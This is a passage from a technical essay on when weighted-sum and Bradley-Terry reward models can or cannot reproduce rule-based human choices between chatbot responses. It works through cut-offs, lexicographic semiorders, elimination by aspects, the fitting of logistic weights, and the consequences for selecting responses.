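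In practice, Debreu's theorem rarely applies directly. Kohli and Jedidi argue that real attributes come in finite steps, since prices differ by at least the smallest coin and instruments measure weight and length with limited precision. A dataset also contains finitely many responses, so some set of weights always reproduces a lexicographic chooser's decisions within it. However, the required weights have no upper limit. For example, if an automatic scorer reports accuracy to six decimal places, a strict priority on accuracy is very hard to express as a sum.

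A strict priority for accuracy over brevity is hard to believe in, because hardly anyone would accept a far longer answer for a millionth of a point of accuracy. People who say that accuracy comes first probably mean that it does so only when the difference in accuracy is large enough, or only until accuracy reaches some standard.

### Cut-offs and recoding

Suppose a user accepts a response only if accuracy and brevity both reach 5. She accepts responses that score (5, 5) and (10, 10) and rejects (10, 4) and (4, 10). If a weighted sum with weights $a$ and $b$ and a threshold $t$ reproduced these four decisions, all of the following would be true:

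$$\begin{aligned}
5a + 5b &\ge t, & 10a + 10b &\ge t,\\
10a + 4b &< t, & 4a + 10b &< t.
\end{aligned}$$

Six times the first inequality plus four times the second gives $70a + 70b \ge 10t$. Five times the third plus five times the fourth gives $70a + 70b < 10t$. Both can't be true, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four inequalities, even if weights can be negative.

On a graph, the options that a weighted sum accepts all lie on one side of a straight line. If it accepts two options or rejects them both, it must therefore do the same with every point on the straight line between them. No weighted sum can accept (5, 5) and (10, 10) while rejecting (10, 4) and (4, 10), because (7, 7) lies between both pairs and would have to be both accepted and rejected.

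Choices between pairs lead to the same contradiction without any threshold. A user who applies the cut-offs picks (5, 5) over both (10, 4) and (4, 10). Adding the two comparisons gives $10a + 10b > 14a + 14b$, so $a + b$ must be negative. But she also picks (10, 10) over both (10, 4) and (4, 10), which requires both weights to be positive.

A weighted sum cannot reproduce the disjunctive rule either, for a similar reason. Someone who requires a perfect 10 on at least one attribute accepts (10, 0) and (0, 10), so a weighted sum would have to accept (5, 5), the point halfway between them. But this person rejects (0, 0) and (9, 9), so the sum would also have to reject (5, 5), which lies between those two points.

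Both problems can be solved by recoding each score as 1 if it reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't, then adding the results. With two attributes, the conjunctive rule requires a total of 2 and the disjunctive rule a total of at least 1. With three attributes, a threshold of 2 gives an intermediate rule that requires meeting any two of the standards. The original weighted sum failed only because each attribute's contribution had to be linear in its score. The recoded sums are also additive utilities, but each contribution jumps at the cut-off.

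But the jump must come at the person's own cut-off. If the analyst places it at 4 instead of 5, the recoded sum wrongly accepts (10, 4) and (4, 10). An analyst who doesn't know the cut-off has to estimate it along with the weights.

Recoding also works when people apply cut-offs first and then weigh the options that pass. The new score is the ordinary weighted sum minus a large penalty for each failed cut-off. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum can't exceed 10, so a penalty of 10 is large enough. If the chatbot user requires at least 5 on everything, responses B and C keep their scores of 7.1 and 7.5, while D drops from 7.0 to −3.0 and A, which fails twice, drops from 5.8 to −14.2, so C wins. If she raises the accuracy cut-off to 7, C drops to −2.5 and B wins, as her rule requires.

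This penalty also ranks the rejected responses, with D above A. If the user finds all rejected responses equally useless, no additive utility can represent that. Suppose she is indifferent between (4, 4), (10, 4) and (4, 10). Then raising either accuracy or brevity from 4 to 10 adds nothing to the sum, so (10, 10), which she accepts, must score the same as (4, 4). An analyst can avoid the problem by recording only whether she accepts each response, or by leaving out pairs in which both options fail. Otherwise, her random picks between two useless responses will look like evidence about her weights.

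The same argument rules out an additive utility for a person who lowers the minimum required of every score until some response meets it, and so chooses the response whose worst score is highest. The worst score is itself a valid utility for this person, but it isn't additive.

Recoding can merge or separate levels as well as mark passes and fails. Kohli and Jedidi describe a student who rated sixteen hypothetical notebook computers and cared about speed first, then memory, then brand. The student preferred Dell and Compaq to unbranded computers but was indifferent between the two brands. No lexicographic order of the attributes reproduced the ratings until the researchers merged Dell and Compaq into one level.

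Another student put every Dell above every other computer, compared price next, and used the difference between Compaq and unbranded machines only to break the remaining ties. Brand therefore came both before and after price. A weighted sum can still reproduce this order if Dell gets 6 points, Compaq 1 and no brand 0, and a low price gets 4 points, a medium price 2 and a high price 0. The most expensive Dell scores 6 and the cheapest Compaq 5, and the rest of the order also follows. Kohli and Jedidi's general method treats each level as a yes/no attribute and gives it a weight greater than the sum of all the weights below it.

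### Requirements on combinations

Recoding one attribute at a time isn't enough when a requirement concerns a combination of attributes. For example, a programmer might trust a chatbot's answer if it either cites the documentation and quotes the relevant passage, or includes code and a test that the code passes. This rule has the form "(P and Q) or (R and S)".

Let a citation, a quotation, code and a test have weights $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, and let $t$ be the total an answer needs to be accepted. The programmer accepts an answer with only a citation and a quotation, and one with only code and a test, so $p + q \ge t$ and $r + s \ge t$. Adding these gives $p + q + r + s \ge 2t$. He rejects an answer with only a citation and code, and one with only a quotation and a test, so $p + r < t$ and $q + s < t$. Adding these gives $p + q + r + s < 2t$, which contradicts the first sum, so no weighted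 sum of these four features can reproduce his rule.

Each feature is already a yes or a no, so there is nothing left to recode within it. The rule fails the independence condition for additive utilities because a quotation is worth a lot to this programmer when a citation comes with it and may be worth nothing otherwise. It fails even though all four features are desirable and adding one never makes an answer worse. Giesen and colleagues note more generally that no linear model of this kind can reproduce some rankings of options, whatever value the analyst gives each level.

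A utility exists here, since one can score every acceptable answer 1 and every other answer 0. To write it as a weighted sum, the analyst has to add a feature for the combination, such as "has a citation and a matching quotation". Four features form only six pairs, but 29 form 406, and the number of longer combinations grows even faster, so it helps to ask people which combinations matter to them.

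### Cycles and reading order

A lexicographic semiorder can produce a cycle of preferences, which no utility function can represent. Suppose a user prefers the more accurate of two chatbot responses, but chooses the briefer one when their accuracy scores differ by 1 or less. Given three responses with accuracy and brevity scores of (7, 4), (6, 5) and (5, 6), the user prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

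She prefers (6, 5) to (7, 4), because the accuracy gap is only 1 and the response is briefer. For the same reason she prefers (5, 6) to (6, 5). But (7, 4) is 2 points more accurate than (5, 6), so she prefers (7, 4) to (5, 6). A utility would need

$$u(7,4) > u(5,6) > u(6,5) > u(7,4),$$

which would make a number greater than itself. No recoding of the scores helps, and neither does adding features for combinations, because the result would still be one number per response.

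Rounding behaves quite differently from a semiorder, despite the resemblance. If the user puts accuracy scores of 6 and 7 in one band and 4 and 5 in another, (7, 4) and (6, 5) tie on accuracy and both beat (5, 6). Her preferences are now lexicographic on a coarser scale, and a weighted sum of the recoded scores can reproduce them. However, a one-point gap in accuracy counts between 5 and 6 but not between 6 and 7. A modeller who replaces a semiorder with bands therefore gets a usable score but some wrong answers near the band edges.

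Adding random error to a fixed score doesn't produce cycles either. In a logistic choice model, the option with the higher score is chosen more than half the time, so the majorities over many repeated choices rank the options in a single order. Hüyük and colleagues model people who ignore small differences and also make mistakes. They give three options for which such a person's choices still form a cycle, with each option more likely than not to be chosen over the next.

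Cycles can also arise when a person is willing to trade one attribute for another. Tversky studied a broad family of rules in which a person takes the difference between two options on each attribute, transforms it, and adds up the results. The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case in which the transformation turns small differences into zero. Suppose instead that a user squares the accuracy gap and multiplies the brevity gap by 1.5. Every difference counts, and enough brevity can make up for any loss of accuracy. With the same three responses, a one-point gap on each attribute favours the briefer response by 1.5 to 1, but a two-point gap favours the more accurate one by 4 to 3, so the user's preferences again form a cycle.

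Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, rules in this family avoid cycles only if every transformation is linear, which makes the rule an additive utility. With two attributes, the transformations can be curved but must have the same shape up to a change of units. A cycle in someone's choices is therefore evidence against any fixed score, but it doesn't show that the person follows a non-compensatory rule.

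Pooled data can also contain a cycle when every person's preferences are transitive. Suppose three users put accuracy, completeness and brevity first respectively, and responses A, B and C score (9, 3, 6), (6, 9, 3) and (3, 6, 9) on those attributes. The accuracy and brevity users prefer A to B, the accuracy and completeness users prefer B to C, and the completeness and brevity users prefer C to A. No score can reproduce this cycle of majority preferences, even though a weighted sum can reproduce each user's choices perfectly.

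Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model, which gives each response a single score, can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycles. They also show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if there are at least three labellers and each ranks the responses uniformly at random. Real labellers agree more than that on many questions, so the first result is more informative. It is also a good reason to fit weights for each person before pooling people's choices.

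A fixed score cannot reproduce satisficing, because the choice depends on where the user starts reading. The chatbot user with cut-offs of 5 takes B from one starting point and C from another, so B would need a higher score than C in the first case and a lower score in the second.

If the analyst knows the reading order, she can include it in the score. For four responses, she can subtract 4 points for each cut-off a response fails, then subtract the response's position in the reading order, from 1 to 4. B then scores −2 and C −3 when the user reads from A, and the scores swap when the user reads from D. Failing responses always score lower, because a response that fails a cut-off gets at most −5 and one that passes them all gets at least −4. The score now depends on a response's position, so it predicts which response the user will take but not which the user would prefer after reading them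 all.

### Elimination by aspects and similar options

Elimination by aspects amounts to a lexicographic rule whose order varies randomly, so weights that halve from one aspect to the next reproduce a user's choice on any single occasion. The rule can therefore be written as a weighted sum of yes/no aspects, with weights redrawn at random for each choice. This makes it a random utility model, as *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) notes. In such a model, the user behaves as if she draws a utility for each option at random and chooses the option with the highest.

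The logistic choice model is a random utility model too, but it keeps the weights fixed and adds a separate, independent error to each option. The odds between two options $x$ and $y$ are then

$$\frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = e^{U_x - U_y},$$

whatever else is on offer. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) singles it out among the standard model's limitations.

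The property causes trouble when two options are nearly the same, as with the two recordings of the Beethoven symphony. Suppose a chatbot offers a user two responses. X is accurate, which she gives a weight of 5. Y is complete, which she gives a weight of 3, and friendly in tone, which she gives a weight of 1. X and Y share no aspects, so she picks X with probability 5/9 and Y with probability 4/9.

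Now the chatbot adds Z, a reworded version of Y that replaces the friendly tone with a closing summary, also with a weight of 1. The weights of all the aspects add up to 10:

- With probability 5/10 she draws accuracy and picks X.
- With probability 3/10 she draws completeness, which eliminates X, and then picks Y or Z with equal probability.
- With probability 1/10 she draws the friendly tone and picks Y.
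- With probability 1/10 she draws the summary and picks Z.

X therefore wins half the time, and Y and Z a quarter each. The odds of X over Y have risen from 5:4 to 2:1, because Z takes most of its share from Y. A logistic model fitted to the pairs would keep the odds at 5:4 and give X only 5/13, or 38 percent.

The difference between elimination by aspects and the logistic model comes entirely from the shared aspect. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) shows that the two models coincide when each option has exactly one aspect and shares it with no other option. Replacing the weighted sum inside the logistic model with a curved or stepped utility would not remove the difference, because the constant odds come from the independent errors.

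*RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes the same objection to logistic models of human feedback on AI messages. Its example has three guesses at a person's favourite pet, two of which, "cat" and "feline", are near-duplicates.

Similarity also matters when users compare only two options, as in most data on AI responses. If the weight of Z's summary rises from 1 to 2, the user picks X and Z equally often when choosing between them. Any fixed score must therefore be the same for both, which implies that the user should pick each of them over Y equally often. But the user picks X over Y 56 percent of the time and Z over Y 67 percent of the time, because Y and Z share so much that the summary counts for more.

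Under elimination by aspects, the option whose aspects have the larger total weight is always the more likely choice from a pair, since shared aspects add the same amount to both totals. A recoded weighted sum can therefore predict perfectly which of two responses a person will usually choose, but still predict poorly how often they will choose it.

### Results for each rule

The table assumes that every combination of scores can occur. Recoding means replacing each attribute's scores with new values, one attribute at a time. A fixed score means any single number attached to each option.

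| Rule | Weighted sum of raw scores | Sum after recoding | Any fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, whole-number scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lexicographic, continuous scores | No | No | No |
| Take-the-best with yes/no cues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elimination by cut-offs in a fixed order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conjunctive or disjunctive, accept or reject | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-offs first, then weights | No | Yes, if the order of rejected options doesn't matter | Yes |
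| Highest worst score | No | No | Yes |
| "(P and Q) or (R and S)" | No | No, unless the analyst adds combined features | Yes |
| Lexicographic semiorder | No | No | No |
| Satisficing | No | No, unless reading order is an attribute | No, unless the score depends on reading order |
| Elimination by aspects | No | Only the likelier winner of each pair | Only the likelier winner of each pair |

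## What happens when linear weights are fitted to rule-based choices

Fitting software returns weights for any set of choices, even when the person choosing does not trade one attribute off against another. For example, a logistic regression on the choices of a user who follows a lexicographic semiorder will produce one weight for accuracy and one for brevity, although no fixed score can reproduce that rule. These weights may predict most of the user's choices, but how well they do so depends heavily on which pairs of responses the user sees.

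### A user who ignores small gaps

Suppose a user chooses the more accurate of two responses if the accuracy gap is larger than $d$, and otherwise chooses the briefer one. We scale each attribute so that the largest gap is 1. Let $x$ be the first response's lead in accuracy and $y$ its lead in brevity, with negative values when it trails. We assume that $x$ and $y$ are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1.

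A linear rule picks the first response when

$$x + k y > 0,$$

where $k$ is the weight on brevity relative to accuracy. When one response leads on both attributes, the user and the rule agree, so all the errors fall on conflict pairs, which make up half of the total. In a conflict pair, let $u$ be the size of the accuracy gap and $v$ the size of the brevity gap. The rule can go wrong in two ways:

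- The user ignores the accuracy gap because $u < d$, but the rule follows it because $u > kv$. This happens in a share $\int_0^d \frac{u}{k}\,du = \frac{d^2}{2k}$ of conflict pairs.
- The user follows the accuracy gap because $u > d$, but the rule lets brevity outweigh it because $u < kv$. For $k$ between $d$ and 1, the share is $\int_d^k \left(1 - \frac{u}{k}\right)du = \frac{k}{2} - d + \frac{d^2}{2k}$.

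Together these come to

$$\frac{d^2}{k} + \frac{k}{2} - d$$

of conflict pairs, and half of that among all pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $k = \sqrt{2}\,d$, or about $1.414d$, and an error rate on conflict pairs of about $0.414d$.

| Largest gap she ignores, $d$ | Best $k$ | Errors, all pairs | Errors, conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.283 | 4.1% | 8.3% |
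| 0.3 | 0.424 | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 10.4% | 20.7% |

With $d = 0.2$, the best linear rule predicts 96 percent of the user's choices correctly, which would probably satisfy an analyst. But about 85 percent of its errors are of the first kind, in which it picks a response for a small lead in accuracy that the user doesn't care about. For example, if one response leads by 0.15 on accuracy and the other by 0.3 on brevity, she always takes the briefer one and the linear rule always takes the more accurate one.

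The exact value of $k$ matters little. Any value from 0.2 to 0.4 keeps the error rate on conflict pairs at 10 percent or below, compared with 8.3 percent at the best value. Doubling the weight on brevity within this range therefore barely changes accuracy.

Logistic regression maximises likelihood rather than minimising errors, but here it gives nearly the same ratio $k$ of brevity weight to accuracy weight. At the best fit, the chosen response's expected lead on each attribute under the model equals its actual average lead. For this user, the actual average lead is $d/2$ on brevity and $(1-d^2)/2$ on accuracy. When the logistic curve is steep, the model's average lead on brevity is close to $k/3$, so $k$ is about $1.5d$. With $d = 0.2$ and plenty of data, the weights are about 18.1 for accuracy and 5.4 for brevity, and the error rate on conflict pairs is still 8.3 percent.

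The fitted model is better at predicting which response the user will pick than at estimating the probability of that choice. Suppose one response leads by 0.19 on accuracy and the other by 0.1 on brevity. The logistic model estimates a 95 percent chance that the user will pick the more accurate response, but the user picks the briefer one every time. More data of the same kind will shrink the standard errors but won't correct the estimated probabilities.

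### The same user with different weights

Now suppose that brevity gaps run from −2 to 2, perhaps because the chatbot has started to offer some much longer answers, while the user's rule and the accuracy gaps stay the same. If brevity gaps are measured as a fraction of their new maximum, the problem is identical to the old one, so the best linear rule makes as many errors as before. But on the original brevity scale, each unit now gets half the weight, and the best $k$ drops from 0.283 to 0.141. An analyst who compared the two fits would conclude that the user now cares half as much about brevity.

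Someone who traded accuracy for brevity at a constant rate would have the same $k$ in both datasets. For the user with a threshold, $k$ only balances the brevity gaps she happens to see against the accuracy gaps near $d$. If the analyst applies the old weight of 0.283 to the new pairs, the error rate on conflict pairs rises from 8.3 to 15.4 percent.

Narrowing the accuracy gaps to between −0.5 and 0.5 leaves the best $k$ at 0.283 but doubles errors to 16.6 percent of conflict pairs, because more of the gaps are small enough to ignore. If no accuracy gap exceeds 0.2, brevity decides every choice and the best weight on accuracy is zero. A user who puts accuracy first would then look like someone who cares only about brevity. This could easily happen with a chatbot whose answers are all about equally accurate, and the weights would be dangerous if a later batch included a badly wrong answer.

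Analysts often standardise the attributes, dividing each by its range or standard deviation, because raw units are hard to compare. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Nobody can weigh 70 points against 0.4 without knowing something about the two distributions. Among plausible applicants, test scores run from 500 to 800 and grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0.

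Standardising makes the units comparable but doesn't make the threshold user's weights stable. Her standardised weight on brevity no longer changes when the brevity gaps double, but it doubles when the accuracy gaps halve. Only her accuracy threshold $d$, measured in the units in which she notices accuracy, is stable, and a linear model doesn't estimate it.

Johnson and Meyer (*Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, 1984) looked for such shifts in real choices. They fitted a logistic choice model to people's choices of apartments from sets of different sizes, and used protocol analysis, which infers people's reasoning from what they say while choosing. The fitted parameters changed with the size of the set, as expected if people were changing how they chose. They had also expected the model's predictions to get worse, but the data did not support this. Stable accuracy is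 therefore weak evidence that the weights are stable.

### When one attribute decides everything

The logistic weight on accuracy grows as $d$ shrinks. In the example above, it is about $3.6/d$, or 18 when $d$ is 0.2 and 363 when $d$ is 0.01. When $d$ reaches zero, accuracy decides every choice and the weight has no finite value.

Suppose a user makes 100 choices between responses that differ by one unit of accuracy, and always takes the more accurate one. The logistic model gives each choice a probability of 99.3 percent when the weight on accuracy is 5 and 99.995 percent when it is 10. A larger weight always makes the data more probable, so no finite weight fits best. Statisticians call this separation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a proof that a Bradley-Terry model has a finite best fit. The proof assumes that every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and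 1, which is not true of a user who always decides by accuracy.

Most software returns a finite number anyway, because it adds a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$ and $n$ such choices, the fitted weight solves

$$\frac{n}{1 + e^{w}} = \lambda w.$$

For the same user and the same 100 choices, the fitted weight $w$ is 3.4 when the penalty $\lambda$ is 1, 5.2 when it is 0.1 and 7.2 when it is 0.01. Collecting 1,000 choices instead of 100 has the same effect on $w$ as cutting $\lambda$ to a tenth. In a Bayesian model, the prior on the weights acts as the penalty.

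All three weights predict the same winner, so the difference between them doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to know which response comes first. It does matter if the analyst uses the size of the weights. For example, averaging weights over users gives the most consistent users an influence that depends on the penalty. For any lexicographic chooser, the ratio of the weights is no more reliable than their size.

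A small sample of choices can be linearly separable even when the rule behind them isn't linear. For the user with $d = 0.2$, the best line is wrong on 4.1 percent of pairs, so it fits a random sample of 20 pairs perfectly 43 percent of the time. When it does, the weights have no finite estimate. With 100 pairs, that line fits perfectly only about 1.5 percent of the time. Anyone who estimates weights for individual users from a couple of dozen comparisons will regularly run into this problem.

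### Why linear models often predict well

A linear model predicts 96 percent of the threshold user's choices, even though it completely misdescribes how she makes them. Psychologists found many similar results in the 1960s and 1970s, and some concluded that the real rule hardly mattered for prediction. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reviewed the evidence in 1974, and Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz argued in 1979 that a linear model can predict decisions made by a process with a different structure.

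Dawes (1972) says in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that linear models work well when the relationship is conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on an attribute never points to a worse outcome, whatever the values of the other attributes. Cut-offs and strict priorities both satisfy the condition. Dawes and Len Rorer simulated various non-linear models of this type and found that linear approximations correlated highly with them.

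He also pointed out that errors in measuring the attributes make the best rule more linear. He and Mark Gold showed this for a conjunctive rule, and later found that Frederic Lord had done so in 1962. Suppose a user needs accuracy and brevity of at least 5, but the analyst has only imperfect ratings of both. A response rated 5 on each has a one in four chance of really meeting both standards, if the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, a response rated 10 for accuracy and 4.3 for brevity has the same chance. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the brevity rating can fall to about 3.1 without changing that chance. A predictor based on noisy ratings should therefore let a high rating on one attribute partly offset a low rating on the other, even though the user accepts no trade-offs.

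Random inconsistency in the judgments does less harm because, in ordinary regression, it shrinks all the weights by the same factor on average and so leaves their ratios unchanged.

Approximately correct weights also predict nearly as well as the best ones. Dawes considered four uncorrelated attributes, two of which should count twice as much as the others. A model that doubles the wrong two still produces scores that correlate 0.80 with the correct ones. He then tested the idea on real prediction tasks. For each task, he built 10,000 models whose weights had the right signs but random sizes, and measured how well their predictions correlated with the true outcomes.

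| Task | Judges | Linear models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Assigned values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

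Equal weights beat the judges on all five tasks, and random weights beat them on four and tied on one. In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. Predictions from equal weights on the three attributes still correlated 0.97 with these values. Dawes wrote that random weights did better on average than weights fitted to the judges, though by his own figures they did so on only three of the five tasks.

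These results are good evidence that linear models can predict grades and diagnoses, but a preference model must predict the choices of one particular person. For that task, a high correlation leaves more room for error than it seems to. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution and correlate 0.97, they still rank about 8 percent of randomly drawn pairs in opposite order. Such disagreements are far more common among pairs with close scores.

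Which model fits better also varies from task to task. Birnbaum (1973) describes two studies from 1971 that compared a linear model with a multiplicative version of the conjunctive rule. Einhorn asked 37 people to rank hypothetical jobs, and the multiplicative model correlated better with the rankings of 32 of them. Goldberg studied different judgments and found that the linear model fit better.

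Changing the scale of the attributes can reverse a result. In a study that Dawes describes in the later paper, 43 loan officers used financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Robert Libby found that 77 percent of the officers did better than linear models of their own judgments. Lewis Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions and rescaled them. After that, 72 percent of the models did better than the officers.

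### Choices between good responses

Eric Johnson, Robert Meyer and Sanjoy Ghose replied in 1989 that this robustness can break down when attributes are negatively correlated, meaning that an option strong on one tends to be weak on another. Negative correlation produces more conflict pairs, which are the pairs where a linear model of a non-compensatory chooser makes its errors.

For the user with $d = 0.2$, the best linear rule's overall error rate is 8.3 percent of the share of conflict pairs, provided the sizes of the gaps stay the same as that share changes. With the same user and weights, the rule would be wrong on about 1 percent of all pairs at HelpSteer's share of 11.9 percent, about 4.5 percent at BeaverTails' share of 53.8 percent, and 8.3 percent in data consisting only of conflict pairs.

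A choice between good AI responses is closer to the negatively correlated case, even if accuracy and brevity are unrelated across all the chatbot's responses. Suppose both scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a developer keeps only the responses whose two scores add up to at least 15. One response in eight passes. Among these, the correlation between accuracy and brevity is −0.5, because a response with one mediocre score can pass only if its other score is high. The share of conflict pairs rises from a half to two thirds.

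If the developer instead removes every response that another one beats on both attributes, all the remaining pairs are conflict pairs. Either kind of filtering is likely when a system generates many candidates and shows people only the best few. Training data that pair a strong model's response with a weak model's are closer to the examples that made linear models look robust. Weights fitted to these strong-weak pairs can be very accurate on them and much less accurate on filtered pairs.

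*Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicts that people will use more information, and make more trade-offs, as attributes become more negatively correlated. If so, some users who skip attributes when the choice is easy will weigh them when it is hard, and a weighted sum will describe their choices better than the calculation above suggests. This change would apply to attributes skipped as a shortcut, but not to requirements such as a pharmacist's insistence on the correct dose.

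### Differences that people fail to notice

Good responses are also harder to compare because the remaining differences are often easy to miss. A subtle factual error may matter a great deal to a user who never spots it. Xing studies how this affects a Bradley-Terry model that gives each response its own score, without requiring the score to be linear in any attributes.

In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one response over another are

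$$\ln \frac{P}{1-P} = \eta + \beta \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of taking the first response shown. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and $\eta$ is zero, the fitted scores are just the true values multiplied by $\beta$. If attention varies between pairs, a 52 percent preference could mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that one is much better and few people noticed.

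A Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value. When the log odds are small, Xing proves, its fitted scores approach those that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \rho_{ij} \left( \ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j) \right)^2,$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the observed log odds for a pair, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the fitted scores, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve that pair. In other words, the fit is a weighted least-squares compromise between all the pairwise results. The proof doesn't depend on why the log odds take the values they do, so it also covers choices made by non-compensatory rules, as long as people make enough mistakes to keep each probability close to a half.

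Fitted linear weights cannot reproduce a cycle. For the user whose preferences among (7, 4), (6, 5) and (5, 6) form a cycle, all three responses get the same score if each preference is equally strong and each pair appears equally often. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the user has a clear preference on each.

The compromise can also rank a worse response first even when the preferences contain no cycle. Xing's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. People choose A over B and A over C with log odds of $\varepsilon$, but B over C with log odds of $5\varepsilon$, because the difference between B and C is much easier to see. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time and B beats C 88 percent of the time, so the majority chooses the better response in every pair.

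If each pair appears equally often and C's score is fixed at 0, the least-squares scores are $8\varepsilon/3$ for A and $10\varepsilon/3$ for B. The model ranks B first because people choose B over C by a wide margin. An exact fit at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives the same order and puts A's chance of beating B at about 47 percent, although people choose A over B 60 percent of the time.

Solving the same equations for any three log odds shows when this happens. With equally frequent pairs, B ranks above A whenever

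$$\ell_{BC} > 2\ell_{AB} + \ell_{AC}.$$

In the example, this is 5 against 3. The order also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If people see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on how often each pair appears. One of its scores is the least-squares compromise with every pair counted equally, estimated without assuming that a Bradley-Terry model is correct. This is an improvement for a leaderboard, but the score still puts B first in Xing's example because the pairs were already equally frequent. Ranking by average win rate also puts B first, since B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent. A rule that picks the response that beats each of the others head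 to head would choose A.

Fitting a more flexible reward model to the same choices can't solve the problem. Xing shows that any set of true values is consistent with the observed probabilities if the defaults can differ from pair to pair. Even without defaults, any values that agree with every majority will fit, given suitable levels of attention. Making up for low attention also takes many more labels. If people choose the better of two responses 52.5 percent of the time, it takes at least 324 comparisons to identify the better one with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If attention halves, it takes at least 1,296.

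Xing looked for the effect in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes across 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where a Bradley-Terry model was exactly right. Fewer than 1 percent of the simulations reached 4.2 percent.

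The misfit is small. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. When ties were counted as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5 percent level. The votes also came from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can create cycles even when every voter has consistent preferences, so the cycles aren't specific evidence of limited attention. A leaderboard of models is also an easier case than a choice between individual responses, because each model's score averages over many prompts. The data therefore give a reason to doubt that a single score is exactly right, but they don't show that the order of the models is badly wrong.

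An older experiment that Xing reanalysed gives better evidence that attention varies. Twenty-five people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the correct answer and the size of each gap. The effect of a one-step gap on the log odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. The same gap clearly produced different log odds in different people, though some of that sixfold difference may reflect eyesight or effort, and judging angles is not the same as judging essays.

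### What goes wrong when a system selects responses

Systems usually use a preference model to pick one response from several, and a few errors in predicting choices between pairs can then become frequent failures.

Suppose a user wants the most helpful response with an accuracy score of at least 5. A chatbot has three candidates, with accuracy and helpfulness scores of (4, 10), (5, 6) and (9, 3). She rejects the first because its accuracy is too low, and chooses the second because it is more helpful than the third.

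A weighted sum with weights $a$ for accuracy and $h$ for helpfulness would need to satisfy

$$5a + 6h > 4a + 10h \quad \text{and} \quad 5a + 6h > 9a + 3h.$$

The first inequality requires $a > 4h$ and the second $a < 0.75h$. No positive weights satisfy both. Negative weights can, but they would rank a response that is worse on both attributes above a better one. With positive weights, the system picks (4, 10), which the user refuses, if accuracy counts less than 1.4 times as much as helpfulness. If accuracy counts more than that, it picks (9, 3), the less helpful of the two responses she would accept. Estimating the weights more precisely can't help, because no positive weights rank (5, 6) first.

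Suppose the same user chooses between responses whose accuracy and helpfulness scores always add up to 14, with accuracy spread evenly from 4 to 10. One response in six falls below her accuracy floor. When both responses in a pair pass, she takes the more helpful one, and when only one passes, she takes that one, which is the more accurate. Among pairs with at least one passing response, the first case accounts for 71 percent and the second for 29 percent. Because the scores have a fixed total, a weighted sum can only favour the more helpful response in every pair or the more accurate response in every pair. Logistic regression and minimising the number of errors both produce a sum that favours helpfulness.

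That sum is right on 71 percent of the pairs, which may not look alarming for data on human preferences. But a system that uses it will always choose the candidate with the lowest accuracy. With $n$ candidates, the chance that this one falls below the floor is

$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^n.$$

With one candidate, the system has a 17 percent chance of picking a response the user would refuse. This rises to 52 percent with four candidates, three times the rate from picking at random, and to 95 percent with sixteen. If the developer raises the weight on accuracy above the weight on helpfulness, these failures almost disappear, but the user then always gets the least helpful candidate.

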